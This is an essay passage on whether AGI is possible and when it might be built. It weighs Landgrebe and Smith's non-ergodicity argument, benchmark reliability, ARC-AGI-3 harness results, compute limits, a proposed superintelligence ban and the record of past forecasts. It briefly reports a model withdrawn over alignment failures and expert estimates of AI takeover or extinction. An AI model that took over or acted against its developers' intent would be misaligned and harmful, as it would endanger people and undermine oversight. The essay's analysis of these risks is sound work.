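According to Fjelland (2024) in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reply that Dreyfus's case applies only to programs that follow logical rules and don't learn. A neural network can learn to recognise cats from photographs without anyone stating the rules, although no one can list everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, handled tacit knowledge of this kind. Expert players often can't say more about a position than that it has "good shape". But he thinks such successes belong to an idealised world very different from the one people live in.

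This does limit what AlphaGo shows, but computers aren't confined to board games. A robot with cameras and touch sensors can sense and change its surroundings, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. A program can also intervene without a body. When an AI agent changes a line of code and reruns the program to see whether a fault has gone, it is doing a small experiment on what caused the fault.

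A defender can answer that a robot still hasn't grown up among people. But Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might educate a machine as we educate a child, and Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sees no reason why AGI must arrive fully formed. It is also unclear how much contact with the world intelligence needs. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, yet she graduated from university and became a successful writer. She still had touch, smell and a family, so her case shows only that intelligence doesn't need every human sense.

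Fjelland also borrows a story about a psychiatrist whose patients keep getting worse despite his best efforts. The story makes sense only once we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Knowing where the patients are helps us understand them in a way that knowing their brain chemistry wouldn't. Readers learn this from a single sentence, without having been there. Fjelland says we can do so because we too live in the world. That may be true of us, but the story doesn't show that living in the world is necessary to make use of the sentence.

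His evidence from chatbots is out of date. He tested Mitsuku, which had won the Loebner Prize five times, by asking whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered correctly but called the question dumb, and couldn't explain why. A few years later, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test described earlier. Passing doesn't prove that GPT-4.5 understands handshakes, but a program can evidently talk about them convincingly without having hands.

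### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe is a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They first made their case at length in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In outline, it runs:

1. Computers carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
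3. Complex systems behave in "non-ergodic" ways, so learning from their past behaviour can't guarantee good performance in the future.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, either by writing equations or by training a network.
5. So no machine will ever have general intelligence.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, takes in energy from outside and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts come and go, and how they affect each other depends on what they are and on their surroundings. Small differences at the start can grow into large ones later. A mechanical watch is complicated, but its maker can predict what it will do, so Landgrebe and Smith would call it a "logic system" instead. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, gives the weather and the stock market as examples of complex systems, since no model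 can reliably predict whether it will rain on your street at 3 p.m. a month from now.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no model can capture the behaviour of a whole complex system. They accept that partial models exist, and count language models among them because these produce mostly correct grammar. They don't claim that the mind is anything more than physical.

### What "non-ergodic" means

A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over all possible runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. The average will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls it 10,000 times or 10,000 people roll it once each.

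Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble they take from Ole Peters, who writes about ergodicity in economics. In each round, a player's money is equally likely to grow by half (× 1.5) or shrink by 40% (× 0.6). The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But over a long run a single player has about as many wins as losses, and a win and a loss together multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The player's money is therefore multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of roughly 5%.

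Two rounds are enough to see the difference. These are the four equally likely results for someone who starts with $100:

| First round | Second round | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | $225 |
| Win | Loss | $90 |
| Loss | Win | $90 |
| Loss | Loss | $36 |
| | **Average** | **$110.25** |

The average has gone up, yet three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few players with enormous winnings account for the high average.

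Landgrebe and Smith connect this with machine learning. A program learns from n examples by reducing its average error:

average error = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] ÷ n

Here f(x) is the program's answer to case x, y is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart the two answers are. A program with a low average error in training can be expected to have a low error in later use only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of case with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never satisfies this condition, because it is non-ergodic and keeps producing cases that the training data didn't cover. Google's flu model is a plausible example of the problem.

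The gamble doesn't support this step. Anyone who knows the two multipliers can model it perfectly, and a program could learn them from a few rounds of play. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

A process can also be non-ergodic without producing new kinds of cases. Suppose a box contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and you draw one and keep tossing it. Across all the coins, half the tosses are heads, but your coin will give only heads or only tails. That makes the process non-ergodic, yet you can predict every later result from a single toss. Constant novelty would be much harder for a learner. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need evidence, beyond the mathematics of ergodicity, that human life contains too much novelty for any machine to handle.

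### Can a large network or a simulated brain get round the problem?

In 1989 mathematicians proved that a large enough neural network of a simple kind can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network could imitate it. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. It applies to a fixed range of inputs, while the world keeps changing. And it assumes a stable function to imitate, which they doubt.

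They are right that existence isn't enough. Every great novel exists among the possible strings of letters, but that doesn't help anyone write one. Their doubt about a stable function is weaker, because behaviour that changes with the circumstances can still be a fixed function of those circumstances. The word "bank" means one thing in a loan application and another in a fishing guide, but the rule that links the whole sentence to its meaning can stay the same. Language models work this way, taking the conversation so far as their input.

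Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith draws on physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

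The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom. The last point would rule out human intelligence too, since a real brain can't predict an open environment either. If a simulated brain responded to each situation as the original person would, it would be as intelligent as that person.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that we can never get models of complex systems. They say explicitly that they don't claim these systems would be uncomputable if we knew how they worked. Their "impossible" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it depends on what people can find out and not on a law that forbids artificial general intelligence.

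### What benchmark scores can show

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI's rising benchmark scores, which many people would cite against them, are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained why it was abandoning the benchmark, on which the best systems were then scoring nearly 80%.

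OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 couldn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. Landgrebe and Smith report that 82 of these problems (59.4%) had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that test questions or answers had got into the training data (contamination).

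Contamination raises a system's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. If no correct solution could pass the tests for the 82 flawed problems, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The audit therefore shows that the scores are hard to interpret, but not that they are too high overall. The 59.4% figure covers only problems that were difficult for o3, so flaws are probably less common in the rest of the set.

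Landgrebe and Smith also compare scores of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified with the roughly 23% that leading models scored on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it was released. They acknowledge that the gap is partly due to the newer tasks being harder. But the 23% is also old, and OpenAI reports that the pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise could come from contamination too, and OpenAI has since audited Pro for flawed tasks. The rise therefore doesn't settle the matter either way, though it does show how quickly evidence about what AI can't do goes out of date.

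Other kinds of test have similar problems. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between anonymous answers from two models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if ten versions are equally good, the one with the luckiest votes will look better than it is.

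Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this shows that AGI is impossible. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show machines failing on sequences of text that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because almost any twenty-word sentence is new and language models handle new sentences all the time. They presumably mean new kinds of problem, which would make the prediction worth testing.

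### Does AGI require a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, thinks the 2022 book confuses two meanings of "cannot". Its evidence is that no *known* mathematics can fully model a complex system, but its conclusion requires that no *possible* mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith do not offer the kind of proof Rapaport thinks their argument needs, such as Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction.

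In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath". This is a reasonable guess about the near future, but it doesn't justify "never", since, as Rapaport notes, our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

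He also denies that AGI needs a complete model of the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Aircraft also fly through turbulent air, which Landgrebe and Smith's book describes as one of the simplest systems that nobody can fully model. An engineer who wants a machine to do what people do can look for any method that works, whether or not the brain uses it.

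They have answered that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, because nobody knows how to model, at any level of accuracy, even how a parrot deals with an unfamiliar situation. But once they accept that language models are useful partial models, the dispute is about how good partial models can become. That is a question for experiments, and a general argument about complex systems can't answer it.

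Even if the goal is a humanlike mind, it needn't be a copy of any particular person's. Meteorologists can simulate a storm that behaves like a typical hurricane, though they can't say days in advance which houses a real one will hit. Simon thinks a machine might similarly behave like a person of ordinary intelligence, even if no model can ever predict all of one person's choices. He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce every nuance of a human drummer but still made music.

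### People also learn from limited experience

Nobody has seen more than a small sample of the world, and the world changes during everyone's lifetime. Landgrebe and Smith's argument, like the Ingenia Theorem, therefore needs an explanation of why it doesn't rule out human intelligence too.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But evolution and a long childhood have prepared people a great deal, and people respond less well than this description suggests. Simon points out that we pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella for a trip next month because we don't know what the weather will be. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters sometimes elect con men.

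He uses this to pose a dilemma. If "coping" with a complex world means managing it as well as a perfect model would allow, then people don't cope. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, then computers may be able to cope too, since they can also follow such rules.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that human intelligence doesn't work by computation, and that whatever the brain does instead has no mathematical model. This could be true, but their argument would then depend on a claim about how brains work that neuroscience hasn't established. They would also still have to show that no machine could achieve similar results in another way.

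The second edition of their book adds that much human skill is unconscious, and that nobody could ever collect training data for it. This argument is close to Dreyfus's and is open to the same reply. A robot that practises a task produces its own data, including data about movements that no person could describe.

### No guarantee of success is not a proof of failure

Even if every step of the argument about changing distributions is right, it follows only that good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later. Landgrebe and Smith draw the much stronger conclusion that machines will never perform well enough.

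The size of the problem depends on how much is new. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 2% of familiar cases and fails in every unfamiliar one. If 5% of cases are unfamiliar, its total error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%

A person who makes mistakes in 8% of all cases would still do worse than the system. But if nobody retrains the system and another 5% of the remaining familiar cases are replaced by new ones each year, about 40% of cases will be unfamiliar after ten years, and the system will do far worse than the person. Retraining it every year on recent cases would keep the unfamiliar share near 5%.

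Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. A driverless car that copes with everything except a child running into the road isn't safe, however rarely that happens. Landgrebe and Smith want driverless cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof in such situations. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable either. Driverless cars may have kinds of accidents that human drivers never have, but he thinks the important comparison is the total number of serious accidents.

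## Could AGI be possible and still never be built?

AGI could be possible and still never be built, but only if something stops the work for good. Researchers might run out of ideas, companies might run short of chips or money, governments might ban the research, or a catastrophe might end it. Any of these could delay AGI by years or decades. To prevent it altogether, the obstacle would have to last as long as there was anyone left who could build it.

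### Will present methods stall?

Many researchers doubt that companies can reach AGI by doing more of what they already do. The best-known evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in a March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

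TechSpot took the question to be about adding computing power and data to existing models, but it covered every current approach. The answer is therefore broader but also vaguer, because people can disagree about what counts as a new approach. Reasoning models had only just appeared when AAAI was preparing its report. If two or three more changes of that size led to AGI by 2030, the 76% could still claim to have been right.

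The figure probably doesn't represent all 475 people either. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body.

People can also doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still think AGI is possible. Of the people who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic. The report's chapter on AI with a body finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance. In the Cybernews poll, far more people thought AGI needs a breakthrough than thought it impossible.

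Critics and company leaders largely agree about what current AI lacks. In an April 2026 interview described by Tom's Guide, Hassabis listed continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it can use a user's correction days later only if other software has saved the correction and shows it to the model again. Consistency is a problem because a model may solve a hard mathematics problem and then make an elementary logical error. LeCun has long argued that language models also don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly. Marcus thinks neural networks will stay unreliable on unfamiliar problems unless engineers combine them with symbolic methods.

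All three men take these gaps seriously but disagree about the date. Hassabis evidently thinks researchers can close them in two or three years, while LeCun estimates about ten. Forecasting a date from a list of missing abilities therefore also requires a guess about how hard each one is to supply.

### Unfamiliar problems and the ARC-AGI-3 games

One supposed gap between AI and people has narrowed very fast. ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded, designs puzzles to test how well AI handles problems it hasn't seen before. Its newest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then reach it. People can solve all of the games, but when the set launched in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%.

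The same model also scored much higher, 99.9%, on the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". With the Provider Adapter harness, it could use features OpenAI had designed for it, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could keep using earlier work.

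| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so part of the apparent gain came from a change of software. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

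OpenAI has a reasonable case for its own setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored far higher once it could retain its reasoning. Customers can use the same settings, so the higher score may be a better guide to what the product can do. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra can't yet do that.

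The results therefore weaken the argument that AI will stall on unfamiliar rules more than the argument that it will stall on memory. Astra can clearly work out unfamiliar rules. With OpenAI's features, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Memory looks more like a remaining weakness, since Astra's score depended heavily on how outside software managed its memory.

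ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and a good score doesn't show that a model could keep learning in a job for months.

If progress stalls, the most likely result is a delay while researchers look for better approaches. AI has been through several "winters", when funding and interest fell after disappointing results, and people returned to the subject each time. A stall would prevent AGI permanently only if every approach failed, including attempts to copy the brain, or if people gave up and no later generation tried again.

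### Chips, power, data and money

Progress could also slow because companies can't keep increasing the resources they put in. The world's supply of AI computing grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and spring 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That means it doubled about every five months.

Much of this growth used capacity that already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. Companies also had a huge stock of digital text to train on. But once the suitable factories are busy with AI chips, making more means building new factories, and running the chips means building power stations and grid connections. The supply of text is also limited. Models can generate their own practice data in mathematics and programming, where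 a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder for work such as managing people.

Money sets another limit. Second Thoughts puts the cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars, which only five companies have been able to spend. If one model costs $5 billion today and the cost triples every year, it will reach $1 trillion, roughly 1% of the world's annual output, in just under five years. Four years later, a single model would cost about as much as the world produces in a year, so spending growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the world economy far bigger.

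The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Part of his case concerns reinforcement learning, which companies expanded with little extra computing while it was a small share of training. If it uses 1% of a project's computing, increasing it tenfold makes the project only 9% bigger. If it already uses half, the same increase makes the project five and a half times as big. Ord sees a similar problem with letting models think for longer, because a company pays for the extra computing every time somebody uses the model.

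This is a good reason to expect some sources of progress to weaken. But METR's November measurements showed no slowdown, and companies may find cheaper methods, possibly with AI's help. It is hard to predict from the argument alone whether the slowing will start in 2027 or several years later.

Scarcer inputs would mostly delay AGI. If AGI required ten more doublings of computing, they would take about four years at the recent pace and twenty years at one doubling every two years. A shortage would prevent AGI only if growth stopped completely before computing reached the amount AGI needs. No known physical limit makes that likely, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for a 90-minute session of its games would cost 0.6 cents. Engineers may never match that efficiency, but they can improve a great deal before reaching a physical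 limit.

### Why companies' pauses end

AI companies can also choose to stop. In 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company can't easily hold such a pause for long because every week it waits, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

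The same thing happened with the next version. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning it didn't reliably behave as its developers intended. *AI #196*, published eight weeks later, mentions that OpenAI had already released Astra 6.2.

A joint slowdown could last longer, because no company would fall behind by taking part. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its work, and Altman and Musk have also asked for more government oversight. The White House has since let the companies meet to agree on safety standards. OpenAI has proposed that they all publish how quickly their models are getting better at predicting text, to measure the pace of progress. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties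 of the Cold War. A forbidden training run would be harder to detect than an underground nuclear explosion, because it looks much like any other work in a data centre, while the explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres.

Most people who want to slow AGI development don't want to prevent it forever. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) for slowing down now, until security and governance are good enough to allow a sharp slowdown later. According to TechSpot, 70% of AAAI's survey respondents opposed even a temporary halt to AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist, though they answered before the incidents of 2026.

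Sentinel and the AI Futures Project both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so anyone who expects a slowdown should add time to the forecast dates. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, likewise expects longer timelines if companies or governments act together.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

One American proposal would go further, combining a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a companion bill in the House the next day.

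The pause would apply to systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies couldn't train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set safety rules. The permanent ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

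The bill would probably prohibit most of what forecasters mean by AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation, and such a system would almost certainly surpass people in most fields. A system that only equalled the typical skilled adult might be legal. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. Courts would then have to deal with the disputes over definitions described in earlier sections.

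As of December 2026, neither bill had got out of committee. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his in January. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats have since won both chambers. That improves the bill's chances of a vote, but President Trump opposes much milder rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

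Voters seem more willing than Congress. In a survey of over 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reports. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour. Support could weaken once people heard the arguments about jobs and competition with China.

### How long would a ban have to last?

A later Congress could change even a law that calls its ban "permanent". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the bill calls for international agreements because an American law wouldn't stop laboratories elsewhere. To prevent AGI rather than delay it, a ban would have to cover every country able to build it and survive every change of government.

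Small yearly risks add up over long periods. If a worldwide ban has the same chance p of failing each year, whether through repeal, cheating or a secret project, the chance that it still holds after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure each year | Still holds after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
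| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

A ban on AGI with a 1% risk of failing each year would be remarkably stable by the standards of international politics, but it would still probably fail within a century. Any ban with a constant risk, however small, fails eventually, so a ban has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the risk keeps shrinking. If the yearly risk were 2% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the ban would have about a two-in-three chance of never failing. The risk could keep shrinking if people came to regard building AGI as unthinkable, or if some government gained enough power to prevent it everywhere.

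Better technology would make a ban harder to enforce. Suppose AGI would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and better algorithms halve this every two and a half years. After about 17 years it would take only 10²⁵, and chips would be cheaper too, so many more people could attempt it in secret. The bill addresses part of this problem by having the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. But lowering it repeatedly would bring more ordinary computing under control, which might reduce support for the ban even as the need for it grew.

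### Could a catastrophe end the work?

A war or pandemic could stop AI research without anyone deciding to stop it. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there might set the field back by years. But engineers in other countries know how chips and neural networks work and could rebuild. A catastrophe would prevent AGI permanently only if it killed everyone or destroyed industrial civilisation so thoroughly that it never recovered. Two of Samotsvety's forecasters allowed for this kind of catastrophe.

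Some of the most frightening estimates of AI risk are no reason to expect that AGI will never be built, because in most of these scenarios AGI arrives first and causes the disaster. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, as Common Dreams reports. Christiano thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. An exception would be a disaster caused by weaker AI, for example if somebody used it to design a biological weapon.

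The longer AGI takes, the more time there is for some other catastrophe to come first. If each has a constant yearly chance, c for the catastrophe and a for AGI, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is roughly c ÷ (c + a). With a 0.1% yearly risk of a permanent collapse and a 5% yearly chance of AGI, that is about one in fifty. If a ban or a stall cut the yearly chance of AGI to 0.5%, it would be about one in six. A long delay therefore makes it more likely that AGI is never built, even if its cause is temporary, unless the extra time also makes a catastrophe less likely.

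## How accurate have past predictions been?

People have been predicting when AI will reach various milestones since the 1950s, so we can now check many of their predictions. Several founders of the field expected human-level machines within about twenty years and were badly wrong. More recently, AI has mostly reached particular test scores and milestones sooner than forecasters expected. Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to judge because very few of the predicted dates have passed.

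### What the founders of AI predicted

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He is better known for writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually date this prediction to his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management*, which would make the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early predictions in their original sources, dates the sentence to 1960, so the deadline was 1980.

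The sentence is also milder in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. He predicted what machines could technically do, whereas AI Impacts' definitions require machines to do everything more cheaply than people. He was still wrong, since no machine in 1980 came close to what he predicted.

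Marvin Minsky may not have made the famous prediction attributed to him, about a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Brad Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quotes him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach was a careless reporter who misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That prediction was much too optimistic, but it is much vaguer than the one in *Life*.

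The mathematician I. J. Good gave clearer dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 15 years later in 11 years, though he was now predicting a more capable machine.

These men weren't typical of their field. In 1972 a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found that 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Muehlhauser thinks most researchers had learned to avoid optimistic dates by the mid-1970s. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder, said that progress would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years".

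Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made better predictions than most. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component does an easily described job. Two years later he wrote that imitating the brain's nerve cells was promising in the long run but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. Today's neural networks fit his description fairly well, though they run on ordinary digital chips and took much longer than two decades to become impressive.

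### Is AGI always twenty years away?

An old joke about AI is that it is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) were for AI to arrive 16 to 25 years later. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate gave a date within five years of their own expected death.

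Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the two had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and several people, including Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Both men agree that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

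| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

Experts and outsiders differ, although both groups are small. The difference doesn't show that experts are more accurate. People who already think AGI is near are more likely to choose a career in it, which could explain the top row.

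Even after the correction, the predictions cluster around twenty years, but this is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because someone who expects AGI in three centuries has little reason to publish a date. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews.

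Armstrong and Sotala also argue that AGI predictions are likely to be poor whoever makes them, because people become good at judgements they make often and can soon check. A weather forecaster gets that feedback every day, while someone who predicts AGI may wait decades for it.

### How AI Impacts' milestones turned out

Forecasts of smaller steps can be checked sooner. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 specific milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. His grades are approximate, because deciding when AI first reached a milestone takes some judgement.

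The researchers' 2016 predictions held up well. By one count, six milestones arrived sooner than their median date and six later, and they had correctly picked 2023 as the year AI would write a good high-school history essay. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been almost certain that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 made much less accurate predictions about the same list of milestones. Nine milestones arrived sooner than they expected and none arrived later. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, a program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey, although the median estimates for those five ranged from four to ten years.

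The count of nine milestones early and none late exaggerates the bias, however. The earliest date the 2022 researchers gave for any milestone was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. A better sign of error is that eight of the 32 milestones arrived so early that the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it happening. If their probabilities had been accurate, we would expect about three.

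Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. If a problem always sounds "six years away", people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the true answer is 2023, the first group will be off by one year and the second by five, though both reasoned in the same way. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted milestone date moved three years later, half the shift expected if everyone answered this way.

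Experienced forecasters also find AI difficult to predict. On 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus users did better than a simple statistical formula, but their advantage was about 70% as large as it was across all questions.

### Test scores since 2022

Later gradings mostly show the same tendency to underestimate progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity, and 38 of its questions have since been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated language models' future scores in mathematics and other subjects.

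Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate. AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

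Benjamin Todd also graded forecasts he had made as a member of the institute's panel. The table compares some of his and other people's forecasts with what happened.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
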